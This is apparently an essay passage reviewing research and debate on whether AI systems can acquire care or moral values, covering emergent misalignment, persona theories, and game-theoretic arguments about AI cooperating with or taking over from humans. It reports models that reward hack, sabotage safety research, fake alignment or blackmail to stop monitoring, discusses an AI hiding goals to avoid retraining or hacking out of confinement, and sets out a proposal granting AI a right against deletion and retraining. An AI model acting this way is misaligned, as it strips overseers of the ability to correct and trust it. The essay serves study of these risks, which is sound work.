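The philosopher Paul Thagard has argued that a mother's care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. TechCentral.ie concludes that machines could at best simulate care, and that the simulation might fail when incentives change. But a mechanism without hormones could produce reliable care, just as a robot arm works without blood. The problem is that nobody has shown how to build one. International Business Times UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that the proposal is still theoretical.

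In Hrdy's account, human mothers evolved to depend on help and sometimes abandoned newborns when they lacked it. Maternal care also favours a mother's own children, sometimes at the expense of others. An AI with a faithful copy of maternal instinct would therefore abandon us under some conditions, and perhaps favour some people over others. Hinton presumably wants an AI's care to be more dependable and impartial than a mother's.

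### Can developers build a carer?

One proposal on an AI safety forum tries to recreate the conditions that could produce a "caring drive". Researchers would first reward an agent in a simulated world for surviving. They would then add a weaker "baby" agent and reward the first agent only while the baby stayed alive. If the first agent began to protect the baby in inventive new ways, researchers would look inside its network for the mechanism responsible. They would try breaking parts of the mechanism, rebuild it from scratch and direct it toward humans. As in Hinton's plan, the AI is the mother. The writer rejects the idea that people can make an AI friendly by raising it like a child.

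The proposal gives each agent only one baby in its life because maternal care is conditional. If an agent could always get another baby, the writer expects that training would produce agents that can stop caring, since abandoning a weak baby would sometimes benefit them. An agent with only one baby would gain nothing from this ability. He admits that he has no detailed plan, and that the time a baby stays alive is only a proxy for its welfare. An agent could score well by locking the baby in a safe room for ever. Directing the drive to care at humans could also go wrong, as a bird's drive to feed its young does when it feeds a cuckoo chick.

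Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In his small simulated world, people sometimes ask for water and need it within two steps. A "child" network can fetch the water or carry on with its own task, which also earns reward. At first, a "mother" network stops the child from doing harm, and then it leaves. The child learns to grade each action by the harm it would lead to. At each step, it may choose only among actions graded at least one half. If there are none, it must choose among those with the highest grade.

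Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps are left. If the AI carries on with its own task, it does no immediate harm, but it won't have enough time left to replace the water and then serve it. So that choice gets a grade of 0.2, while replacing the water at once gets 1.

If the designers had instead multiplied the reward for each action by its grade, a large enough reward for the network's own task could have outweighed the person's needs. For example, if fetching clean water earns 3 and has a grade of 1, and the network's own task has a grade of 0.2, then, ignoring later steps, the network would leave the person thirsty once its own task was worth more than 15 (0.2 × 15 = 3). The strict limit prevents this however large the reward is. In Balogh's tests, networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, even after the mother had left and their own rewards had grown.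 In a second simulated world, they said nothing harmful in 270 conversations.

Balogh also proves that if neither a learner's goal nor the information it receives depends on what happens to other people, it will learn the same things no matter how much its actions harm them. Care for others then has to come from outside the learner's goal, much as Byrnes would expect. The theorem doesn't cover language models, because the text they learn from is full of descriptions of what happens to other people.

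In Balogh's work, the designers define harm in advance and stop the network from changing the definition or the limit. They can check every kind of situation because their world has only 27. The network's restraint is therefore closer to an imposed rule than to a mother's love, and Balogh says he has no general result on whether the network would keep the limit if it could remove it.

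## What moral values do today's AI systems acquire?

Balogh's network began with no knowledge of people, but a language model learns a lot about them before developers train it as an assistant. Its values, if it has any, could come from pretraining, later training toward a particular character, or rewards for completing tasks.

| Stage | What it could contribute | How researchers isolate it |
|---|---|---|
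| Pretraining | Knowledge of many kinds of people and of how others judge them | Test the model before any later training, or change the text it learns from |
| Character training | One character in particular, such as an honest assistant | Compare the model before and after, or leave out the safety examples |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | Whatever habits earn reward | Give the same model tasks where cheating works and tasks where it can't |

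A value, as opposed to mere good behaviour, should carry over to new kinds of decisions and affect what a model does when nobody is asking about that value.

### Training toward a described character

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document to create training examples and to rank possible responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). The constitution relies mostly on principles but includes a few absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

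Claude can learn a description of its values in some detail. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its core values before Anthropic published it. Askell confirmed that the text was part of Claude's training.

A model can recite a moral code without following it, though. In the constitution's preface, which Currier (2026) reposted, Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. In *Persona vectors*, the company calls its attempts to shape a model's character "more of an art than a science".

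### Whose welfare do models favour?

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a scale of value that would predict each model's choices. On this scale, an outcome *x* has an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

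Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The scale fitted larger models better. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models had them in less than 1% of sets. Larger models also agreed more with one another, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learned from much the same text.

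To find out whose lives a model favoured, the team varied the number of people saved. The value of saving *N* people from a given country roughly followed

*a* ln *N* + *b*,

so going from 10 lives to 100 added as much as going from 1 to 10. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It is hard to imagine that OpenAI meant to teach it either preference.

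Mazeika and colleagues tested for something like inclusive fitness. They described futures in which an AI was copied, and scored each one by multiplying how closely the copies resembled the AI by how much it would reproduce, much as Hamilton multiplied relatedness by benefit. The models' preferences correlated moderately with this score, and above 0.5 for some models. Gradient descent doesn't reward a model for having copies, so this preference, if real, may come from stories about AI systems that try to preserve themselves. The team describes this part of the work as preliminary.

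### Are these preferences values?

If a model prefers feeding ten families to planting a park, it shouldn't prefer the park to feeding twenty families. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested models for this kind of reversal. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives.

| Model | Never reversed, without reasoning first | Never reversed, with reasoning |
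|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Larger models were not reliably more coherent here, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found. But the test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. If a model's responses were unrelated to how attractive each version was, and no two versions tied, it would pass about once in 5,040 tries. The models clearly respond to improvements in an offer, even if not consistently.

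A model's choices also depend on the surrounding task. For *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. The models made some choices in response to bare questions and others while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Their broad priorities persisted across these settings, but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another typically shifted by a factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would change a rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life to about four for one or 25 for one, depending on the direction.

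The logarithm exaggerates such shifts. On a curve like Mazeika and colleagues', a change by a factor of 2.47 corresponds to only 39% of the extra value the model puts on saving ten times as many people. A precise exchange rate between nationalities is therefore poor evidence of a fixed value, and weaker evidence than a model's broad priorities.

Even a consistent preference may not motivate a model to do anything. For *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other language models, which weren't told about the prize, judged pairs of entries.

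| Comparison | Share of wins for the first | Reliable effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% | 0 of 28 model–task pairs |
| An instruction to try hard, against none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" in the instructions, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models were able to write better, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred didn't make them do so. This is strong evidence that the rankings don't work like human desires. Models may still have values, since a conscientious translator might work equally hard whichever charity stood to benefit.

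The models did write worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries for a competition with no such prize. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose. So character training may affect a model's conduct more than the finer preferences it reveals in forced choices do.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites further studies in which models' stated values differed substantially from their choices. People are inconsistent too, as the ethicists who ate meat showed, but they at least have one life and one memory to keep their values consistent.

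### Characters learned from human text

A model may not start with a single set of values, because it learned from millions of writers who disagreed. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, propose that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining. To continue a story about a man asked to recommend a friend for a job he wants himself, it has to represent what both of them want. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

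Some odd behaviour fits this hypothesis. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI taking over the world. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any of Claude's later training rewarded this goal.

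Resemblance to human writing is weak evidence, though, because any system that learned from text would sound like it. Changing the text and seeing whether the assistant changes is more convincing. In 2026, Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of AI systems behaving well to the pretraining text, and the finished assistant behaved better. When they added more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly, it behaved worse.

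### How bad advice spreads

The hypothesis could also explain a result that surprised many researchers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious responses to questions unrelated to programming. Models trained this way sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior emergent misalignment.

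Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Correct advice didn't have this effect. Models without safety training also became malicious, so the bad advice wasn't just undoing that training.

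On Marks and colleagues' account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose a network starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is honest and 1% sure that it is malicious. An honest assistant would give a particular piece of dangerous advice 1% of the time, by mistake, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one such example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is

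(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%,

and after a second it is 96%. This is the same reasoning by which the girl in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model worked out her mother's values.

If the user had asked for the bad advice, perhaps as an example of what to avoid, an honest assistant would give it as often as a malicious one, so the probability that the assistant is malicious would stay at 1%. Experiments with a method called inoculation prompting support this. When researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it, the model didn't become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare the method to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. But they think the evidence is against the strictest version of their idea, in which training only updates such probabilities.

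Wang and colleagues also separated the network's activity into many patterns, called features, and found one that was active in every malicious model they examined. This feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the malicious models behave better.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Training on bad medical, legal or security advice made at most 35% of a model's answers misaligned, but strengthening a single feature in one well-behaved model raised the share to 62%. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. When the team searched a million web documents, many of those that activated the harmful features most were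 stories about villains and domination.

Training the models on those stories did not reliably make them malicious, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The hypothesis would explain this difference, because a villainous answer to a user is much stronger evidence of what the Assistant is like than a story about a villain. But the difference might also come from some feature of machine-written text. According to Vetter and colleagues, every earlier dataset known to cause emergent misalignment was machine-written too.

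There is further evidence that pretraining matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on a set of questions before any training on bad behaviour. They could use these recordings to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after that training, even when they used the pretrained model.

Emergent misalignment passes one test of a value, because it carries over to new kinds of decisions, but it is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 examples of good behaviour to remove it from a model that had learned to write insecure code. This looks more like a switch between characters the model had already learned than like a person's slow loss of conscience.

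### Is there anything behind the character?

One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments is difficult to explain if a network only simulates whichever character is speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a *user* was tossing a coin to decide what to ask for. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant help with mass poisoning. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before character training, the same network gave each result a probability of around 50% across many versions of this test.

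Character training must have caused this preference, and it affected words that were not the Assistant's. The Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network wrote, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own and the Assistant is just a mask. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment can show which explanation is right.

A network could also behave deceptively without simulating a deceitful character. Marks and colleagues imagine one that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers trained the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject came up. Bob would be telling the truth, but the network would be concealing information it has, so studying only the characters' values would not reveal the deception.

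### When cheating earns reward

Character training may conflict with reinforcement learning, which rewards results. A model may learn to write code that passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with their training. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, was the most reliable of the remedies they tried for preventing this spread.

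Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that the model could earn reward only by cheating. They then checked whether it would, for example, blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague to gain influence.

Models that learned to cheat became more likely to engage in such misconduct, while models trained on a version without the loopholes did not. Models that cheated after being told during training that cheating was acceptable in this case scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Cheating earned the same reward with or without this message, so the reward alone can't explain why misconduct spread only without it. Whether it spread depended on what cheating implied about the model that cheated.

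Other results are more mixed. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in their 2026 replication. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks, and it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. How far misconduct spreads therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether training a model on certain documents could protect it in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model praised cheating and defended this view in debates. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. All four runs with the documents scored higher for misconduct than all five without them. If the documents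 had made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 126 times.

Documents could still create a new association, though they failed to override the existing one between cheating and bad character. When the researchers used documents that linked cheating with particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat took on those views.

This is a reason for caution about constitutions, since a model can state a belief, and even argue for it, without the belief affecting what it learns next. But Anthropic also ranks responses by how well they fit its constitution, whose values mostly agree with what people have already written about good character. Jose and Stastny's documents had to work against the associations in existing writing.

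### Inherited culture or a proxy for reward?

Neither a proxy for reward nor human culture alone seems to explain what models acquire. If models acquired only a proxy for reward, a model that learned to cheat on tests would try to pass tests but would have no reason to frame a colleague. It also wouldn't matter whether someone had called the cheating acceptable. Models that acquired only human culture would presumably cheat about as often as the people they learned from, but Jose and Stastny's cheating models ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time.

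The evidence therefore suggests that both reward and human writing shape a model's values. Reward teaches a model to cheat, and associations from human writing determine what other behaviour it learns along with cheating. These associations resemble inherited culture more than a human conscience, because models learn them without ever having depended on anyone or lost a friend. Pursuing the proxy can be dangerous even when a model has no villainous character. For example, after OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company's systems during a test in July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored.

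Good behaviour can spread as well. Good examples restored Wang and colleagues' malicious models even when the examples had nothing to do with ethics. That is encouraging for developers who want to draw out a kind character. But those models had all behaved well before, so the examples may only have brought back a character that earlier training had made easy to recover.

AI systems' values could come to depend less on human writing as developers use more reinforcement learning. Programs that started from random weights and learned chess or Go entirely from reward got their goals from that reward alone, because they had no human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would give language models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character in human writing. They had not noticed this during 2025, when such training grew substantially,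 but they consider it plausible for the future. If it happens, we could infer less about future models from evidence that today's models have inherited some human morality.

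## Would AI systems have reason to cooperate with humans?

On the cooperation account, an AI that training left with no concern for people might still treat them well, because even two agents that want only paperclips do better in a prisoner's dilemma if both cooperate than if both defect. Some people hope for this from very capable AI systems, which they expect either to find that honesty serves their goals or to reason their way to it, as the traveller in the desert reasons her way to paying the driver.

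### What would a paperclip maker trade for?

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that agents following functional decision theory, or something close to it, cooperate with one another only when it gets them more of what they want. He was responding to some people's suggestion that an AI of this kind would leave humanity a few stars even if it wanted only paperclips, because such agents cooperate.

To show this, he changed Newcomb's problem so that the predictor puts a million dollars in the closed box whatever the player is going to do. The agent then takes both boxes. It also defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, since defecting earns 5 instead of 3 and the rock can't respond. People who release an AI and hope for the best are in much the same position as the rock.

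There is an exception. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the other players refuse to cooperate with anyone who exploits rocks, and the rest are rocks. Cooperating with everybody earns 3 on average, while exploiting the rocks earns

5(1 − *f*) + *f* = 5 − 4*f*,

so the AI should spare the rocks if *f* is above one half. This makes Drescher's hope more exact, that the strong will spare the weak because of those who are stronger still. Soares doubts that distant aliens would punish an AI for exploiting humans. They would also need a great deal to offer, because the AI could gain so much of the universe by betraying us.

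People might have more leverage if they kept the AI on a computer it couldn't escape from, and released it only in return for a share of what it would later control. Soares expects that it would simply hack its way out, but he considers the bargain anyway. Let *h* be the chance that people release an AI that would keep its word, and *t* the chance that they release one that would break it. If the bargain gives people a share *s*, the AI gets more by being honest only if

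*h*(1 − *s*) > *t*.

To get half of everything, people have to be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a treacherous one. If they ask for only 1%, a 60% chance of releasing an honest AI and a 59% chance of releasing a treacherous one are far enough apart. Asking for less therefore helps, but only if people can tell the two kinds of AI apart at all. Soares thinks they probably can't if the AI is a neural network that nobody understands, because a treacherous AI can make every argument that an honest one can. He adds that anyone who could read an AI's mind well enough to check its promise could probably build one that wanted to help. This second claim is less certain, since an auditor can often spot fraud without being able to run the business.

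### How language models play

The training data of today's language models includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so the case for cooperation is already available to them. In 2025 Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado tested whether reasoning makes these models more cooperative. In their public-goods game, each player had 100 points and could keep them or put them all into a pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the players. In a group of four, a player who contributes gets back only 50 points from her own contribution, but if all four contribute, they finish with 200 each.

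OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while the company's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, contributed only 20%. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found something similar that year in a repeated game in which models could join a group that punished free riders. Some ordinary models kept up high levels of cooperation, while reasoning models in the o1 series often free-rode.

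These models may simply have calculated correctly, since contributing does lose a player 50 points. Games in which cooperation can benefit a player are more informative. In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. When that chance was 75%, matches lasted only 1.33 rounds on average, too short for tit for tat to hold off defectors. Google's Gemini then almost stopped cooperating. OpenAI's model kept cooperating, and other players exploited it. Gemini played better, but a person who depended on its cooperation could lose it when the game was likely to end soon.

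Superrational players, in Hofstadter's sense, should cooperate with exact copies of themselves regardless of their other goals. In 2025, Olivia Long and Carter Teplica tested this with a repeated public-goods game, telling models that they were playing either another AI or themselves. Models instructed to be selfish tended to contribute more when told they were playing themselves, as superrationality recommends. But models instructed to pursue the common good tended to contribute less, which no decision theory in this debate explains.

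The experiments used imaginary points, in games the models could recognise, and developers have since replaced many of the models. Zhou and Ackerman also found that models didn't write better when doing so would win money for outcomes they preferred, which is another reason for caution, because points may not motivate models either. Even reliable cooperation between copies of a model would do little for humans, who aren't copies of it, and might just make the AI systems more united in their dealings with humans.

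### Might an AI care a little?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested to Soares in 2023 that even an AI with no selfish reason to spare people might do so if it cared about them very slightly. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he objected to how confidently Soares and Yudkowsky expected an AI to care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

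An AI could also kill people without wanting their atoms. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the Earth would freeze if an AI surrounded the Sun with machinery to collect energy. But the Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI willing to give up a billionth of the Sun's energy could leave us all of our sunlight. Christiano estimates that humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on giving weaker creatures what they want.

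Christiano argues that selection barely acts against a small amount of kindness because it uses so few resources, so whether a mind has it depends on accidents of how it developed. Humans, the only example of a highly intelligent species, do have it. Yudkowsky and Soares list many accidents that made humans kind, such as their need to trade favours and their way of imagining other minds. Christiano thinks the length of the list counts against their argument, because if many separate causes each added some kindness, another mind would probably have a few causes of its own. AI systems, for example, learn from human writing and are rewarded for treating people well.

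Soares answered that there are many ways to care about what a creature wants, and most of them would not be good for us. An AI might grant people's wishes without considering how that would affect them. He doubted that even humans have the kind of concern Christiano described. He thought that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would want to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it asked for. Christiano replied that when ordinary people find that someone hates their help, they try something else. He added that an AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human welfare to work out that people don't want to die. Soares partly conceded, saying he now thought it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and alter them to suit itself.

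Christiano seems right that nobody should be nearly certain that AI systems would have no kindness toward humans. One kind species is weak evidence that AI systems would be kind, but the opposing argument is also mostly guesswork about minds that nobody has seen. A commenter on the exchange raised a more serious problem, that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Most people would prefer that hens not suffer, but most of them still eat chicken. Slight concern protects those who don't obstruct other goals, and humans may well obstruct an AI system's goals because they live on a planet full of useful materials.

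Christiano also accepts that an AI would eventually stop being kind if it were trained for long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

### Wild animals or farm animals?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will create this handicap. AI development meets the conditions for natural selection, since companies build different systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it even if none of them wants a dishonest AI.

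A less scrupulous AI could also spread quickly. If it gained 2% relative to its competitor each time companies chose what to copy, it would go from 1% of the market to half in about 232 rounds. That would take 19 years if companies chose once a month, but less than eight months if AI systems did the copying every day.

Hendrycks expects the mechanisms that made humans generous to work against us in the case of AIs. Favouritism towards relatives would leave us out. Competition between groups would too, because once humans contributed nothing, a group of only AIs would beat a mixed one.

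In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions. People have killed dogs that attacked them, or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones get copied. Engineers also partly understand what they are changing. They borrow ideas from competitors, so AI systems don't evolve in separate lines as wild species mostly do.

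They warn that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

Unlike Belyaev's foxes, though, an AI could hide what it wanted from its developers. Boudry and Friederich reply that this worry assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. That reply seems too quick. An AI that cared only about paperclips, and not about itself, would still have a reason to hide that goal, because developers who found out would retrain it and it would then make fewer paperclips. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave aside arguments of this kind, since they are answering a claim about evolution. Developers can also train bad habits into a model by accident, as they did with the models that learned to cheat on tests.

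Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that it would be gravely dangerous for AI systems to "go feral", meaning to copy themselves and compete for computing power without human supervision. So the dispute is largely about how long people will keep control of the copying, and evolutionary theory can't settle that.

### A moral AI that loses its customers

People could also keep control and gradually stop choosing well-behaved AI. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, work out how this might happen. In their model, people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once, with an AI acting for each of them. Some people are selfish and care only about the standard payoffs. Others are conditional cooperators, who get a bonus from mutual cooperation. If the bonus is 3, a conditional cooperator values the outcomes like this:

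| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If a conditional cooperator thinks the other side will cooperate with probability *p*, she expects 6*p* from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* from defecting, so she needs *p* to be at least one half to cooperate. Selfish people always defect, and she can't tell who is selfish. If conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population, none of them can be confident enough to cooperate, so everybody defects and earns 1.

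Now let each person choose between two AIs, and let the other side see the choice. The moral AI can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI can do either. A conditional cooperator who sees that she is facing a moral AI has nothing left to fear, so she cooperates. If nobody else uses the moral AI yet, choosing it raises a conditional cooperator's payoff from 1 to 6 when she meets another of her type, and lowers it from 1 to 0 when she meets a selfish person. With a share *x* of conditional cooperators, she gains on average if

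5*x* > 1 − *x*, which means that *x* must be above 1/6.

Moral AI can therefore bring about cooperation even when conditional cooperators are far too rare to achieve it alone. Not all conditional cooperators adopt it, because two of them can cooperate if just one has a moral AI. Adoption settles when 5*x*(1 − *m*) = 1 − *x*, where *m* is the fraction of conditional cooperators who use it. Selfish people never choose it, because they do better by exploiting those who do. The payoffs below leave out the bonus.

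| Share of conditional cooperators | How many of them use moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 1/6 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, moral AI makes both them and selfish people richer than they would be without it, but selfish people gain more. Ao and Wu assume that preferences spread when the people who hold them earn more, so the population becomes more selfish. Moral AI then becomes less useful to the remaining conditional cooperators, and fewer of them choose it. The decline stops when they make up a sixth of the population and nobody uses moral AI. Without moral AI, their share would have stayed at 40%, because everybody would have defected and earned the same.

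If people can tell which AI they are facing only 80% of the time, moral AI is less useful, so people give it up sooner and the decline stops at about 21%. If the moral AI's restriction fails one time in ten, the decline continues to about 15.5%, because users sometimes get a chance to defect, which keeps the AI attractive for longer.

Ao and Wu then let either side refuse to play after seeing the other's AI. Suppose both get 1 if either refuses. Everybody, including selfish people, could then use moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't. A selfish person would have no reason to switch to an unconstrained AI, because he would get 1 instead of 3. Selfish people and conditional cooperators would both earn 3, so the share of conditional cooperators would stop falling.

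With the same payoff for refusing, there are other stable patterns in which selfish people still come out ahead, and these can exist whenever conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population. If refusing leaves each side with only 0.5, such patterns can exist when conditional cooperators are as rare as one in twelve. A right to refuse therefore helps if people expect one another to use it, but it helps less when the payoff for refusing is lower.

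The result depends a lot on Ao and Wu's definition of a moral AI as one that cooperates with anybody, like Soares's rock. An AI that cooperated with moral AIs and defected against unconstrained ones would protect its users just as well as a right to refuse, since refusal and mutual defection both pay 1. People's preferences may also not follow money as closely as the model assumes. But if the model is roughly right, Hendrycks's conclusion can come true for almost the opposite reason. He expects constrained AI to lose because the constraints make it less useful. In the model, people want the constraints, and moral AI loses customers because of its own success.

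### A contract with AI

So far, people have chosen AI systems, and the systems have had no say in the choice. The philosopher Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that AI systems with goals of their own would have more reason to keep a fair agreement than to submit to control.

Sekatskaya thinks AI systems could acquire a moral sense from human writing and from the principles developers teach them. They might also see the point of having one, since some rules, such as not killing members of one's own group, help any society survive. But an AI able to rewrite itself could delete its moral sense. She compares this to taking a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. People who do care would refuse it, even for a reward and with nothing to fear. Hinton argued similarly that a mother wouldn't give up her maternal instinct. But Sekatskaya doubts that an AI would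 keep values people had forced on it, particularly if they refused to apply those values to the AI.

She therefore proposes giving qualifying AI systems two legal rights. One is a right to continuity, which would make deleting them a crime. The other is ownership of their weights and the computing resources they need to exist. The systems would pay taxes and be held responsible for any harm they did. People would extend these rights gradually, as each side showed it could be trusted.

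An AI might still break the agreement after gaining its rights. Sekatskaya replies that some AI systems will have come to value people for their own sake, and that the others would watch one another, because any system that tried to seize power would threaten them all. A war would also endanger the power grids and chip factories that people run. She doesn't claim that any of this guarantees peace.

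The proposal would work best while AI systems are strong enough to resist people but still need them. Security would satisfy an AI that mainly feared deletion, but an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would still want our resources. People would also have given up deletion and retraining, which are their main ways of enforcing the agreement. Sekatskaya leaves open how the law should count agents that can copy themselves. If every copy had a right to computing power, an AI could claim more of it by making copies.

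The harm war does to both sides gives humans some protection, though less than it seems. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that even very intelligent agents can end up in a conflict that leaves them worse off than a deal would have. Each must decide before knowing how the other will act, and may have to carry out a threat that looked sensible when it was made. The AI systems might also make peace among themselves and leave humans out, as Hutchins's agents could agree to protect only those able to retaliate.

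### When one side is far stronger

People rarely cooperate with ravens, Hendrycks observes, because ravens have little to offer us. He expects much more capable AI systems to see us in the same way. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, thinks people would have something to offer for longer than this suggests. He imagines an AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc for its paperclips, when people own the zinc. It will buy the zinc if people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by letting it go. Thompson then takes away people's advantages one by one:

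- If people can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, it has to limit what it takes or they will leave.
- If they can't leave, a patient AI still does better by taking part of what they make each year. Say they produce 100 a year as long as it takes no more than 60, and stop for good if it takes everything. Taking 60 is better if the AI values next year's income at more than 40% of this year's.
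- If it has no long-term interest in them, they can make only what they need to live on unless it pays in advance. It can't steal goods that don't exist yet.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish, can't escape, and can't persuade to think ahead. His argument gives good reason to doubt that a strong agent always destroys a weak one, since rulers have usually preferred to tax their subjects. But he assumes that the AI wants what people make. If machines could mine zinc more cheaply, or if people's farmland was worth more to the AI as a site for power stations, the AI would lose by keeping people. A patient AI might then be worse for them, because it would invest in the machines. Horses could still pull a plough as well as ever, but the number of horses and mules in America fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 because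 tractors did the work for less.

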